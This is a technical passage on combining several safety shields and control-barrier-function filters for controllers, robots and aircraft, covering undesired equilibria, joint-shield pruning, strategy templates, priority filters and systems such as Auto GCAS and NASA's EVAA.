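A filter can meet all these conditions and still keep the system from reaching its goal. *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (Mestres, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studies what happens when a filter with one barrier is added to a controller that would always reach the goal by itself. The filtered system may have undesired equilibria, points other than the goal where it comes to rest.

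They prove that these points lie on the boundary of the safe set, where the filter's correction cancels the original motion. For a robot that controls its velocity directly, this happens where the controller steers straight into the obstacle. Suppose the goal is (0, 0), the proposed velocity at position x is −x, and the obstacle is a disc of radius 1 around (3, 0). A robot that starts at (6, 0) drives toward the goal and stops at (4, 0), on the far side of the disc from the goal.

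This equilibrium is a saddle point, so a small sideways push lets the robot slide around the disc. Other undesired equilibria are stable and draw in nearby trajectories. Mestres and colleagues find stable ones even for convex safe sets. For one non-convex obstacle, stable undesired equilibria exist whichever stabilising controller the designer starts with. Changing α or choosing another barrier function for the same safe set doesn't remove an undesired equilibrium. In a plane with a bounded unsafe region, there is always at least one. Filtered systems can also circle forever or drift away without limit, although in the plane suitable filter parameters rule out the circling.

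Several barriers together can trap a system that none of them would trap alone. *A Unified Stability Analysis of Safety-Critical Control using Multiple Control Barrier Functions* (Reis, Carvalho and Aguiar, 2025) shows that equilibria can occur where the boundaries of several obstacles meet and a non-negative combination of the barrier corrections cancels the proposed motion.

Two overlapping discs of radius √2, centered at (3, 1) and (3, −1), now replace the single disc. Their boundaries meet at (4, 0), where the proposed velocity is (−4, 0). The gradients of the two barrier functions there are (2, −2) and (2, 2), and their sum, (4, 0), cancels the proposed velocity. A robot starting at (6, 0) would slide past either disc alone and reach the goal, but with both present it settles in the notch between them, and a small push doesn't free it. The program is still feasible everywhere in the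 safe set, since standing still always satisfies both constraints.

The two cars at the junction stood still because their masks ruled out every useful action. The robot's constraints, by contrast, permit it to back out of the notch and drive around the discs, but the filter only selects the permitted velocity closest to the proposed one. In the hallway experiment of Harms and colleagues, the drone likewise hovered safely in a dead end while its controller kept commanding forward flight, even though the filter's optimization problem was feasible.

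### What carries over to finite games

The direct counterpart of the winning region is the viability kernel, the largest control invariant set within the constraints. A set is control invariant if some admissible controller can keep the system in it forever. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2022), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, distinguish the states that satisfy the constraints now from those in which the system can keep satisfying them. A car two feet from a wall and moving toward it at 100 miles per hour satisfies the constraints now but cannot keep satisfying them. Harms and colleagues note that the intersection of control invariant sets is generally not control invariant, just as W₁ ∩ W₂ can be larger than W₁₂.

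Unlike the winning region, this basic form of the viability kernel is defined without an opponent. The truck, for instance, drives at a known constant speed. If its behaviour is unknown, the filter has to satisfy its constraints for the truck's worst possible acceleration.

Unlike a clash between most permissive shields, an infeasible program doesn't prove that the specifications conflict, because barrier constraints are usually stricter than necessary. They restrict the input before the system reaches the boundary, and how early depends on h and α. If the vehicles ahead and behind are both parked and the car's brakes are weak, a badly chosen α can make the program infeasible even when the car could still stop safely.

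Farkas' lemma doesn't apply to finite action sets because it relies on half-spaces. Proving that a state is blocked instead requires naming, for every action, a shield that forbids it. But finite games need no Lipschitz condition, since each step leads to a definite successor.

Undesired equilibria can also occur on a grid. Suppose a robot always proposes *forward* and a replacing shield substitutes the closest permitted action. In front of a wall, that action may be *stay*. The state then doesn't change, so the shield makes the same substitution at every later step, even if *left* would lead around the wall. With a masking shield, the learner can discover from its rewards that *left* is better.

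## Solving the joint game again

If the system starts in the joint winning region W₁₂, the designer can solve one game for all the properties and replace the separate shields with that game's most permissive shield. This removes every conflict, including those that start many steps before a blocked state, and forbids no action that a correct shield for all the properties could allow. The joint computation can use the separate shields as its starting point.

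### Pruning the intersected shields

Suppose several most permissive shields cover the same states and actions. The following algorithm turns them into the joint shield.

1. Keep only the states that lie in every winning region, and in each of them keep only the actions that all the shields allow.
2. Mark every state that has no action left. In the first round these are the blocked states.
3. In the unmarked states, delete every action that can lead to a marked state.
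4. If some unmarked state now has no action left, go back to step 2. Otherwise stop.

Step 3 deletes an action if any of its possible successors is marked, since the environment could pick that successor. By the theorem on blocked states, the marked states are exactly the conflict region, so the unmarked ones form W₁₂. In these states, an action remains exactly when all its successors lie in W₁₂, which is the definition of the most permissive joint shield.

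In the driving example, step 1 leaves *long* and *short* in s, *enter* in m and no action in c. The algorithm marks c and deletes *enter*, which can lead to c. This leaves m without an action, so the algorithm marks m and deletes *short* in s. The action *long* leads only back to s, so the algorithm keeps it and stops.

The drawback is the longer route. If the long road takes 30 minutes and the tunnel takes 20, the car loses ten minutes on every trip, although nine out of ten drives through the tunnel would have ended well.

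Solving the joint game again can also take little computation. The car from the earlier example moves 0 to 6 cells per step, must not pass cell 10 and may change its move by at most one cell from one step to the next. Its state consists of its cell p, from 0 to 10, and its last move v, which gives 77 states. All 77 are winning for each property alone.

| Round | States marked | Example |
|---|---|---|
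| 1 | 15 | cell 10 after a move of 2: the car must move at least 1 cell but has no room |
| 2 | 10 | cell 8 after a move of 3: the only common action leads to the state above |
| 3 | 5 | cell 5 after a move of 4: the gentlest action leads to cell 8 after a move of 3 |
| 4 | 1 | cell 1 after a move of 5: the gentlest action leads to cell 5 after a move of 4 |

The 46 remaining states are those with p + v(v − 1)/2 ≤ 10. The fraction equals (v − 1) + (v − 2) + … + 1, the distance the car needs to stop when it brakes as hard as allowed. For example, in cell 4 after a move of 4, the separate shields both allow moves of 3, 4 and 5, but the joint shield allows only 3. The car has to brake earlier, but it can still reach cell 10.

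A program can avoid searching all the states in every round by storing, for each state, the number of remaining actions and a list of the transitions that lead into it. When the program marks a state, it goes through that state's list, deletes the actions that can cause those transitions, and lowers the counts of the states where those actions were available. It processes each transition at most once, so the pruning is as fast as solving a single game of the same size.

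If the designer adds a property later, the program can intersect the new property's shield with the existing joint shield and prune again, which gives the same result as starting over with all the properties. Dropping a property is harder because the joint shield doesn't record why an action is missing. If property 2 no longer applies, the car should be allowed to take the tunnel again, but the program can't restore *short* from the joint shield alone. The designer therefore has to keep the separate shields and repeat the computation without the one for property 2.

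### Checking for conflicts before deployment

The designer can stop the same computation after the first round to test whether the shields conflict. If step 2 marks no states in that round, the designer can intersect the separate shields. If it marks some, a system that always starts in the same state may still never reach them. A forward search from the initial state, along actions that all the shields allow, shows whether it can.

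| Finding | What the designer can deploy |
|---|---|
| The search reaches no blocked state | the separate shields, intersected |
| The search reaches a blocked state, and the pruning never marks the initial state | the pruned shield |
| The pruning marks the initial state | no shield for all the properties exists |

When the search reaches a blocked state, the path to that state is a concrete scenario that an engineer can inspect. In the driving example, the path consists of *short*, *enter* and the arrival in c.

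An unfinished pruning is useful only as a test. In the driving example, one round removes *enter* and leaves the car with no action in m, so the block has only moved from c to m. In the tunnel with 50 sections, ten rounds would move the block ten sections towards the entrance, and a car that had entered would still reach it.

Even this test can take a long time if there are many states. Hill, Tilbury and Lafortune write in *Modular Supervisory Control with Equivalence-Based Conflict Resolution* that checking separately designed supervisors for conflicts in advance often requires a lot of computation.

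### What the joint game costs

Suppose the model of the environment has |S| states and |A| actions, each action has at most b possible successors, and the automaton for property i has qᵢ states. For n properties, solving the joint game takes time proportional to at most

|S| · q₁ · q₂ · … · qₙ · |A| · b.

For separate games, the sum q₁ + q₂ + … + qₙ replaces the product. With two four-state automata, the product is 16 and the sum is 8, so solving the joint game takes about twice as much computation as solving the two separate games. The difference grows with each added property.

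The separate shields can reduce this computation. The program has to build a combined state only if each shield's part of it is winning for that shield, and it can skip states that the system cannot reach from its initial state through actions that all the shields allow. In the worst case, however, nearly all the combined states remain.

The environment model is often the larger problem. In Brorholt and colleagues' platoon of three cars, two of them controlled by agents, a central shield has to consider three speeds and two gaps, while a local shield considers two speeds and one gap.

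| Permitted gap | Central shield, 3 cars | Local shields |
|---|---|---|
| below 200 m | under 3% progress after 12 hours, then interrupted | 6.5 seconds |
| below 50 m | 78 minutes | 3 seconds |

At a constant 3 per cent every 12 hours, the whole computation would take more than 16 days. Brorholt and colleagues therefore reduced the largest permitted gap so that they could compute a central shield. This divides the range of each gap by four, and because the central game contains two gaps, it becomes about 16 times smaller. Even then, the central shield took about 1,560 times as long to compute as the distributed one.

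These figures show how much computation a joint game can take when a program solves it from scratch. Brorholt and colleagues did not try starting from existing shields, so the figures don't show how much time the pruning would save that way. They note that a central shield, where it is feasible to compute, may allow more actions and so lead to better policies.

### Strategy templates

One way to avoid solving the full game repeatedly is to store each separate solution in a form that is easy to combine. *Synthesizing Permissive Winning Strategy Templates for Parity Games* does this with strategy templates, each of which describes a large set of winning strategies through conditions on individual moves.

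| Condition | Meaning | Typical purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe move | the agent never makes it | staying in the winning region |
| Co-live move | the agent makes it only finitely often | eventually leaving some states for good |
| Live group of moves | if the agent is infinitely often in a state where a move of the group starts, it makes some move of the group infinitely often | returning to a goal again and again |

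For a safety property, the template needs only the condition on unsafe moves, and it allows exactly what the most permissive shield allows. The other two conditions extend templates to requirements such as "visit the charging station again and again". The paper covers all parity objectives, a standard form that can express any linear temporal logic requirement.

To combine several objectives, the program first computes a template for each and puts all the conditions together. It then checks for conflicts. A state is in conflict if every move there, or every move that a live group offers there, is unsafe or co-live. If no state is in conflict, the combined template is finished, and every strategy that follows it meets all the objectives.

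The program computes new templates only if there is a conflict. It first adds the requirement that the play eventually stop visiting the conflicting states, then computes the templates within the intersection of the winning regions. The loop resembles the pruning algorithm, which also looks for states without a usable action and then steers the agent away from them.

In the worst case, this takes much less computation than solving the joint game exactly. Deciding a combination of just two parity objectives is NP-complete, which means that no known algorithm is always fast. The paper compares templates with an exact method called GenZiel, whose running time has an exponent that depends on the total complexity of all the objectives. For templates, the exponent depends only on the most complex objective.

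In return, the method is incomplete, meaning it can miss solutions. In one of the paper's examples, the first objective is to visit state *b* only finitely often, and the second is either to visit *b* infinitely often or to end up in state *a* forever. Staying in *a* satisfies both. However, the template for the second objective contains a live group of moves towards *b*, which leaves out the option of staying in *a*. The template for the first objective marks the same moves as co-live. The program therefore finds a conflict in *a* and requires the play to leave *a* eventually, which excludes the only solution. It returns an empty winning region, although every state is winning.

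Like the conflict between the two overcautious shields on the narrow road, this one is avoidable, because the second template forbids more than its objective requires. Templates for safety properties can't cause this problem, since they forbid only what those properties require.

According to the paper, the prototype, PeSTel, nevertheless found the full winning region in all 1,400 benchmark instances, although the paper's results table also counts one or two runs that exceeded the ten-second time limit. Most of the benchmarks combine games from a synthesis competition with randomly generated objectives. They are therefore good evidence that the method rarely misses a solution in games of this type, but weaker evidence of how it performs on requirements that engineers write for a real system.

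When the objectives arrived one at a time, PeSTel took 91 milliseconds on average and GenZiel, which had to start over each time, took 208. When all the objectives were known from the start, PeSTel was faster in 93 per cent of the same games but slower on average, at 60 milliseconds against 47. The hard cases for PeSTel were games whose winning region becomes empty. GenZiel detects this quickly, while PeSTel must first work through most of the objectives separately. PeSTel therefore saves the least time when the requirements are incompatible.

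Templates also help when an action fails. The program marks the failed move as unsafe and recomputes only if this creates a conflict. Most of the more than 200 games tested from the competition had no conflict even with 30 per cent of the moves disabled at random. But an action can be indispensable. If the long road in the driving example closes, the joint shield has no action left in s, and the recomputed W₁₂ is empty.

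The original templates assume that the players take turns. *Concurrent Permissive Strategy Templates* (Anand, Baier and colleagues, 2026) extends them to players who move at the same time, as robots in a shared space usually do. In the paper's example, two robots move around a ring of four cells, two of which are green, and one robot has to enter a green cell alone. If it chooses its direction by a fixed rule, the other robot can always prevent this. If it chooses at random, it eventually succeeds with probability 1. A template for this game therefore has to require positive probabilities for certain actions, instead of only listing permitted ones.

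Combining these templates is again incomplete in general, but for a single safety property the templates allow every winning strategy. Anand and colleagues report that the combination succeeded on several examples from the same synthesis competition.

### Shields that change while the system runs

Anand, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Follow the STARs*, turn strategy templates into shields for trained policies. At every step, the shield adjusts the probabilities that the policy gives to actions. It sets the probabilities of unsafe actions to zero. It lowers the probability of a co-live action further each time the agent takes it, and raises the probabilities of the actions in a live group each time the agent could take one of them but doesn't. A parameter γ determines the size of these changes. The shield then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1, and removes actions whose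 probabilities have fallen to a threshold θ or below.

Suppose a robot's policy chooses *work* with probability 0.9 and *charge* with probability 0.1, and the template contains *charge* as a live group. With γ = 0.05, ten visits without charging add 0.5 to the probability of *charge*, which becomes 0.6/1.5 = 0.4 after rescaling. If the robot hasn't charged after 160 visits, the probability of *work* has dropped to 0.1. With θ = 0.1, the shield then removes *work*, so the robot has to charge, and the count starts again from zero.

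Even a single shield of this type can leave no action to choose. If the policy gives an unsafe action probability 1, setting that probability to zero leaves every action with probability zero, even if safe actions exist. Anand and colleagues avoid this by first adding a small amount to the probability of every action.

The user can add requirements while the system is running. The program combines the new template with the old one by the procedure described above, and the shield continues with the result. The guarantee carries over only if the system is in the combined winning region when the update arrives. Suppose the car in the driving example starts with only shield 1 and receives shield 2 on the way. If the car is in s when the update arrives, the combined shield can still forbid *short*. If the car is in m, it is already outside W₁₂, and no shield can guarantee both properties.

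Anand and colleagues point out that many robots can turn around and get back to every relevant place. Such a robot can achieve a new goal from every safe position, so adding the goal never shrinks the winning region. All their examples that add goals one by one have this property. New safety requirements can still shrink the winning region and make the robot's current position a losing one.

### Filters above separate supervisors

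A designer can leave the separate components in place and add a small one that removes only the conflicts. In the driving example, the added component would need only one rule, never to choose *short* in s, and the two original shields can handle everything else.

Hill and colleagues developed such coordinating filters for supervisors of discrete-event systems. Their procedure avoids building the full joint model by simplifying at each step. In each supervised part of the system, it first hides the events that no other part uses and merges states whose difference can't affect any conflict. It then combines two simplified parts. If the combination can block, the designer builds a filter that prevents the blocking. The procedure then hides the events that none of the remaining parts uses, adds the next part and repeats the check.

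The simplification must not hide or create conflicts. Hill and colleagues therefore require the simplified model to conflict with exactly the same partners as the original, as long as those partners don't use the hidden events. This condition is enough to prove that the supervisors and filters together never block.

They tested the procedure on a model of a factory with six machines and five buffers, none of which may overflow or run empty. Each buffer has its own supervisor. The first three supervisors worked together without blocking, the fourth caused a conflict, and the fifth added no new one, so one filter was enough. The largest model the procedure had to build had 136 states, compared with 13,248 for the combined model of all the machines and buffers.

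The result is safe and never blocks, but it is stricter than necessary. It lets the factory process five workpieces at a time, while a supervisor computed from the full model would allow six. Hill and colleagues deliberately accept some excess strictness to avoid an exponential computation. Their filters depend only on the current state of the simplified model, not on how the system got there.

If the procedure of Hill and colleagues yields an empty filter, a solution may still exist, and they recommend hiding fewer details or adding the supervisors in a different order. By contrast, if the pruning algorithm marks the initial state, no strategy can satisfy all the properties.

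### When the initial state lies outside the joint winning region

If the long road is closed, *short* is the only action in s. The pruning then marks s as well, and W₁₂ is empty. No further computation on the same game can help, so the designer has to change the game. The driving example allows several changes.

| Change | Effect |
|---|---|
| Property 2 tolerates a rear collision with a probability of up to 10% per trip | the car may use the tunnel and brakes whenever it reaches c |
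| The model assumes that the truck leaves enough room to stop | *brake* no longer leads to b, so the tunnel is safe for both properties |
| The car can wait in m | m and s become winning, but the joint shield forbids *enter* and the car never gets through |
| The car can wait in m and see from there whether the way through is clear | the joint shield allows *enter* whenever it is clear |

The first change weakens a requirement, and the second weakens the worst-case assumption about the environment. The third shows that the system can come to a standstill even when the joint winning region is non-empty.

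When there are many properties, it helps to know which of them conflict. A program can remove each property in turn and solve the joint game for the rest. If the initial state is still losing, the property stays out; otherwise the program puts it back. After one pass, the remaining properties form a minimal conflicting set, meaning that removing any one of them makes the initial state winning. This works because removing a property never shrinks the joint winning region. For n properties, the program solves n more games, each no larger than the original. If there are several independent conflicts, the designer has to repeat the search after resolving the first.

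If the other agents belong to the same designer, a program can search for the missing assumptions itself. *Contract-Based Distributed Synthesis in Two-Objective Parity Games* (Anand, Nayak and Schmuck, 2023) gives the example of a factory in which one robot has to collect material from a certain cell again and again. This robot has no winning strategy by itself, because a second robot could stay in that cell for ever. The method therefore computes a template for the first robot and the assumption that the second robot always leaves the cell eventually.

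The second robot then has to meet this assumption as well as its own goal. This may require a new assumption about the first robot, so the program alternates between the two until their templates are compatible. In the solution, the first robot enters the cell only when the second grants it access. The paper proves that this process always ends, that its result is correct, and that it finds a solution whenever the two robots could meet both goals by cooperating. If they couldn't, at least one goal has to change.

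A car maker can't negotiate this way with a truck driver or the weather. If no realistic assumption makes the initial state winning, the designer has to decide which requirements matter less and relax or drop at least one of them.

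## Ordering the shields by priority

The designer can rank the shields and ignore the less important ones only where they conflict with the others, instead of dropping a requirement altogether. A priority filter does this at runtime. It needs only the separate shields, so the designer doesn't have to solve a joint game.

Let σ₁, …, σₙ be the shields, listed from the highest priority to the lowest. In each state s, the filter works as follows.

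1. Start with the set A of all actions available in s.
2. Go through the shields in order. For shield i, compute A ∩ σᵢ(s). If this set contains an action, it becomes the new A. If it is empty, skip shield i and leave A unchanged.
3. Let the agent choose any action in the final A.

A most permissive shield allows no actions outside its winning region, so the filter skips it there. The final A is never empty, because the filter starts with at least one action and never replaces A with an empty set.

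| State | Shield 1 first | Shield 2 first |
|---|---|---|
| s | long, short | long, short |
| m | enter | enter |
| c | brake | drive on |
| b | stay | stay |
| f | stay | stay |

The two orders give different results only in c. Whenever all the shields allow at least one common action, the filter skips none of them and returns their intersection, whatever the order.

### What the order guarantees

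The filter maintains property 1 forever from every state in W₁. In these states, σ₁(s) is nonempty, so A equals σ₁(s) after the first shield, and later shields can only remove actions from A. The agent therefore always takes an action that shield 1 allows, and the safety proof for a single shield applies unchanged.

Property 2 has no comparable guarantee, even in the joint winning region W₁₂, as the driving example shows. In s, both shields allow *short*, so the filter allows it too. In c, the filter skips shield 2, the car brakes and the truck hits it. Each trip through the tunnel has a 10 per cent chance of ending this way, so a car that always chooses *short* violates property 2 after ten such trips on average. It could have satisfied both properties by always choosing *long*.

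Reversing the order doesn't help, because the car then keeps driving in c and hits the stopped car, again after ten trips on average. The order has no effect in s, where the car could still avoid both collisions.

A learning agent may still learn that the tunnel is dangerous if its rewards include a penalty for rear collisions. With the earlier travel times, nine out of ten short trips save ten minutes each, so the agent will prefer the tunnel whenever the penalty for a rear collision is equivalent to less than 90 minutes of lost time. Whether Property 2 holds then depends on the size of the penalty, and a shield should prevent that dependence.

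If the designer has also computed the joint shield, it can be placed ahead of shields 1 and 2. In s, it allows only *long*. Outside W₁₂ it allows nothing, so the filter skips it and continues with the separate shields. The guarantee for property 1 still holds, because the joint shield allows only actions that shield 1 also allows. Lexicographic strategies apply the ranking to whole strategies instead of single actions.

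With more than two shields, the filter skips only shields that share no action with the final set, but it may skip more of them than another choice would. Suppose shield 1 allows {x, y}, shield 2 allows {x}, and shields 3 and 4 both allow only {y}. The filter selects x and skips two shields, although y would violate only one. This is correct if property 2 matters more than properties 3 and 4 together, but wrong if the designer meant only that it matters more than either of them.

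### After the filter has skipped a shield

When the filter skips a shield, it loses everything that shield could have contributed. Suppose the car in c can brake hard, in which case the truck hits it with probability 0.9, or gently, which lowers the probability to 0.3. If the truck doesn't hit it, the car returns to s. Shield 1 allows both ways of braking, while shield 2 forbids both because either could lead to a collision. The filter skips shield 2 and lets the agent choose either one, although a collision is three times as likely if the car brakes hard.

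The relative test of Jansen and colleagues offers a better fallback here, because it always allows the least risky of the actions it receives. With δ = 1, using it in place of the skipped shield would allow only gentle braking. The risk calculation has to assume that the agent will also obey the higher-ranked shields later. Otherwise an action may look safe only because of a later escape that those shields would block.

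The filter applies shield 2 again if the agent returns to W₂ by luck. A rule that actively steers the agent back needs probabilities or some assumption that the environment cooperates, because no strategy can guarantee a return against the worst possible environment. The rule also needs a place in the priority order. If recovering property 2 requires an action that shield 3 forbids, the designer has to decide whether a chance of recovery justifies giving up property 3.

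The rule must also cover what happens after an actual violation. *Runtime enforcement of reactive systems using synchronous enforcers* (Pinisetty, Roop and colleagues, 2016) describes each safety property by an automaton with a single violating state, which the automaton can never leave. A shield built from such an automaton stays off after one violation. In the water tank, closing the valve a second too early would end all protection against rapid switching, unless the designer specifies when the automaton resets.

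### Replacing shields in series

Some designs impose a priority order that nobody chose. When two replacing shields run in series, the second has priority because it determines the final action. In c, shield 1 changes *drive on* to *brake*, and shield 2 changes it back. Sending the result through both shields again repeats the same two changes.

Shields in series can also violate one property in cases where a priority filter would satisfy both. On the narrow road, shield A allows {L, M} and shield B allows {M, R}. If the agent proposes L, shield A passes it on and shield B replaces it. If shield B always substitutes R, the car hits the barrier, even though both shields allow M.

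Substituting the nearest permitted action avoids this for a single continuous input if each shield permits an interval and the two intervals overlap. The second shield's correction then moves the action towards the overlap without leaving the first interval. The method can fail if one shield's permitted set has a gap. For example, suppose the first shield for the car that must steer around an obstacle permits [−3, −1] and [1, 3], and the second permits [−2, 0]. If the agent proposes 2, the first shield accepts it and the second changes it to 0, which steers the car into the obstacle. Any value from −2 to −1 would have satisfied both shields.

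Pinisetty and colleagues' enforcer is a replacing shield for programs that run in steps. It passes on every event that its property permits and replaces any other with a permitted one, chosen at random. It must not delay or suppress an event. In one of their examples, two signals must never be on together. If both are on, the enforcer may pass on either signal alone or neither.

Suppose a second enforcer, for a different property, requires at least one of the signals to be on. If the first enforcer switches both off, the second may switch both back on, since its own property permits that, and so restore the event that the first removed. If every permitted replacement is equally likely, this sequence occurs one time in nine.

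Running enforcers in series also causes a problem for properties that need memory. In the design by Pinisetty and colleagues, each enforcer bases its next decision on the events it has already released. If a later enforcer changes one of these events, the earlier enforcer's record no longer matches what happened, and its subsequent decisions may be wrong. Each shield in a priority filter should therefore update its memory with the action the agent actually took.

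Stages in series are less risky if they enforce the same condition. *Layered Safety* (2026) describes a robot controller whose first stage plans a safe path over a short horizon and whose second stage corrects the velocity at each instant. Both use the same barrier function, so the second stage has no separate property that could override the first stage's.

A planned aircraft test shows how a later protection can disable an earlier one. Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues (2022), in *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control*, analyse a hypothetical flight in which a neural network flies one aircraft in formation with another. A safety filter prevents collisions and keeps the aircraft inside a permitted area. Separate safety trips watch the limits of the test envelope and can switch off the network and its filter together, and a human pilot can take control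 at any time. If an evasive turn exceeded the trip limits, the trips would switch off the collision filter in the middle of the manoeuvre, and the pilot would have to finish it.

### Correcting the most urgent pair first

With many robots, the most important constraint changes from moment to moment. *Resolving Conflicting Constraints in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Layered Safety* (Choi, Aloor and colleagues, 2025) ranks the constraints by urgency. Each pair of vehicles has a barrier value, which is the minimum distance that the two can still guarantee to keep by acting together, minus the required separation. At every step, each vehicle's filter corrects the proposed action using only the constraint for the neighbour with the lowest barrier value.

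This is weaker than a priority filter, which would also apply the second most urgent constraint whenever some action satisfied both. The filter also computes a joint correction for the two vehicles, but the neighbour may instead correct against a more urgent neighbour of its own.

In an example from Choi and colleagues, three aircraft start in states where each pair could avoid a collision, but they come too close even though all three try to keep apart. Choi and colleagues call such states a "leaky corner", the continuous counterpart of the conflict region. Finding these states exactly takes too much computation when there are many vehicles, so the method uses learning to keep vehicles out of situations where these states are likely to occur.

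The paper defines a conflict range, the distance beyond which two vehicles can stay safe even if one behaves as badly as possible. For small drones that must stay 0.5 metres apart, it is 1 metre. If every pair is safe and at most one neighbour is within this range, a vehicle can avoid all its neighbours by cooperating with the near one, because the others can keep clear whatever it does. During training, the learner receives a penalty when more than one neighbour is within the range and approaching. The guarantee holds only from one vehicle's point of view, because the neighbours' manoeuvres may interfere with each other.

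In simulations with eight drones, this method had no near-collisions, while two alternatives had near-collisions in about 9 per cent of the recorded data. One of the alternatives learned its barrier function without a model of the drones, so part of the method's advantage over it may come from using a model. With three real drones, the method completed the course in 12.95 seconds. A policy trained without the filter but flown with it took 25.29 seconds, because the filter kept one drone away from a crowded waypoint and that drone had to make a second pass.

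Air taxis are a harder case because they cannot stop in flight. The simulations covered eight of them merging into one corridor and sixteen in two crossing corridors. A near-collision means two vehicles are closer than the required separation.

| Training | Merging: travel time | Merging: near-collisions | Crossing: travel time | Crossing: near-collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no filter, no penalty | 675.6 s | 0.055% | 987.4 s | 0.058% |
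| filter, no penalty | 617.9 s | 0.042% | 780.5 s | 0.129% |
| filter and penalty | 450.5 s | 0.021% | 660.8 s | 0.056% |

The full method was fastest in both cases. In the merging case, it halved near-collisions compared with training that used the filter alone, but in the crossing case it was hardly safer than the policy trained without protection. The remaining near-collisions show that correcting the most urgent pair doesn't replace a joint guarantee.

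### Arbitration between aircraft avoidance systems

Military aircraft already carry automatic systems that overrule the pilot. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) takes control of an F-16 fighter at the last moment to keep it from hitting the ground. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Congressional report commends AFRL for life saving collision avoidance technology* credits the system with saving 11 pilots and 10 aircraft. Engineers later combined Auto GCAS with a system that avoids other aircraft.

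*acas for jagerfly veldig informativt* (2017), a blog's copy of an Aviation Week flight report, describes a test of the combined system. Two F-16s flew towards each other between two mountain peaks, with a hidden difference in altitude for safety. The test pilot said the aim was to force the system to choose between avoiding the other aircraft and avoiding the ground. The system turned both aircraft to the right in a climb, which avoided both dangers, so it did not have to rank them.

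NASA's Expandable Variable Autonomy Architecture (EVAA) adds a rule for choosing between dangers. It has separate monitors for terrain, other aircraft, airspace boundaries and other hazards. In Aviation Week's *Giving Autonomous Aircraft a Moral Compass* (2021), Mark Skoog, who led the work at NASA, explains that a single monitor covering all hazards would be as hard to certify as an artificial intelligence system. But separate monitors may conflict, as when one steers towards rocks to avoid another aircraft and a second steers back towards that aircraft to avoid the rocks.

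Each monitor therefore rates the consequences of not getting control. A component called the Moral Compass compares the ratings and applies the rule "Select Highest Consequence", according to a diagram in Hook and Skoog's *Leveraging ASTM Industry Standard F3269-17*. The ratings come from separate rules of behaviour. According to NASA's *Resilient Autonomy Project Develops EVAA Software*, these rules put human safety first, then avoiding property damage, then the mission. In some circumstances, the software may sacrifice an unpiloted aircraft to avoid a piloted one.

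A switch like this can miss a solution that a priority filter would find. When the terrain monitor wins, it may be able to turn left or right, but only one turn may also avoid the other aircraft. The monitor is certain to choose that turn only if it takes the other aircraft into account. A priority filter would remove the dangerous turn because the second shield forbids it.

NASA tested EVAA extensively in simulators, but the pandemic prevented the team from completing flight tests. NASA reports that the system avoided mid-air collisions at a rate far above the standards then under consideration for small unmanned aircraft. *Resilient Autonomy in the Face of Adversity* (2021), the project's report, adds that EVAA resolved priority conflicts between simultaneous hazards. These results are encouraging, but they are the developers' assessment of simulations. Development continues in industry.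 Shield AI (2025) describes a multi-monitor system it is building with Skoog's company for its own autonomy software.

### Fixed and state-dependent orders

A fixed order can lead to the worse outcome. Suppose the car is rolling towards the stopped car at walking pace while the truck approaches at full speed. If property 1 comes first, the car brakes to avoid a light bump and suffers a severe collision from behind. An order that depends on the state, like EVAA's, can take the severity of both outcomes into account.

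In exchange, the designer loses the guarantee for property 1, because its proof needs shield 1 to come first in every state. If the shields are maximally permissive, the agent still never leaves the union of their winning regions, because the highest-ranked shield that still allows an action keeps the agent in that shield's own region. If violations are also permanent, as the collisions in the driving example are, at least one property is never violated, but nobody can tell in advance which one. A compromise is to keep the most important shield first in every state and vary only the order of the others.

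A changing order can also make the system switch back and forth. For example, after one second, the car between the truck and the stopped car has h₁ = 8 and h₂ = 3. The front barrier requires u ≤ −2 and the rear barrier requires u ≥ 2. A filter that enforces only the constraint with the lower barrier value accelerates the car at about 2 m/s². After another half-second, both values are about 1.8. From then on, accelerating makes the front constraint more urgent and braking makes the rear one more urgent, so the car alternates between accelerating at 2 m/s² and braking at the limit of 8 m/s², switching as fast as the filter can run.

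In their tutorial on run-time assurance, Hobbs and colleagues call such rapid changes chatter and warn that they can wear out actuators and make the ride unpleasant. One remedy is hysteresis, which changes the order only when the other constraint is more urgent by some margin. With a margin of 1 metre, the car in the example would switch to braking only once before h₁ + h₂ reaches zero. Another remedy is a latch, which holds a decision until a separate release condition is met. Auto GCAS, for example, continues its manoeuvre until the aircraft is on a collision-free course. Both remedies delay the system's reaction when the other danger has become more urgent, and neither removes the underlying conflict.

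### Who sets the order

The developers of Auto GCAS ranked "do no harm" first among its requirements, then "do not interfere", then "prevent collisions". Hobbs and colleagues acknowledge that putting collision prevention last may seem surprising. Under this ranking, for instance, the system doesn't take control during landing or aerial refuelling, or when a subsystem it depends on has failed. The pilot can also interrupt a manoeuvre, reduce the safety margins or turn the system off. One pilot told researchers that a single unnecessary manoeuvre would probably lead pilots to switch the system off, which would leave them without its protection. Hobbs and colleagues report that the ranking was critical to the system's acceptance.

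Skoog told Aviation Week that EVAA's architecture doesn't specify how to weigh the consequences. A regulator, or whoever has authority over the area of operation, can supply the rules. Graham Warwick, one of the interviewers, gave the example of an aircraft that loads a city's privacy and noise rules when it enters the city's airspace. Such rules make the priority order explicit and open to inspection, but an aircraft flying along the boundary could keep switching rules unless the designer adds a margin there too.

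The order also affects people outside the vehicle. In the driving example, the car's occupants risk a collision either way, but braking also endangers the truck driver, while driving on endangers the people in the stopped car. A manufacturer that puts property 1 first protects the people in the stopped car by putting the truck driver at risk, which is one reason to let a public authority set the order.

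## Lexicographic preferences over whole strategies

A priority filter compares the shields' action sets one state at a time, so a clash two steps ahead has no effect on its choice. A lexicographic strategy uses the same ranking but applies it to complete strategies. For a strategy σ that starts in state x, let vᵢ(σ, x) be 1 if σ keeps property i for ever against every behaviour of the environment, and 0 otherwise. Strategy σ beats strategy τ in x if

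v₁(σ, x) > v₁(τ, x), or v₁(σ, x) = v₁(τ, x) and v₂(σ, x) > v₂(τ, x),

and so on down the list, as in a dictionary. A lexicographic strategy is one that no other strategy beats. For a car that starts in s, the comparison looks like this.

| Strategy | Property 1 (never f) | Property 2 (never b) |
|---|---|---|
| always *long* | 1 | 1 |
| *short*, then *brake* in c | 1 | 0 |
| *short*, then *drive on* in c | 0 | 1 |

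The first strategy wins under either ranking, whereas the priority filter also allows *short*.

### Solving the games in order

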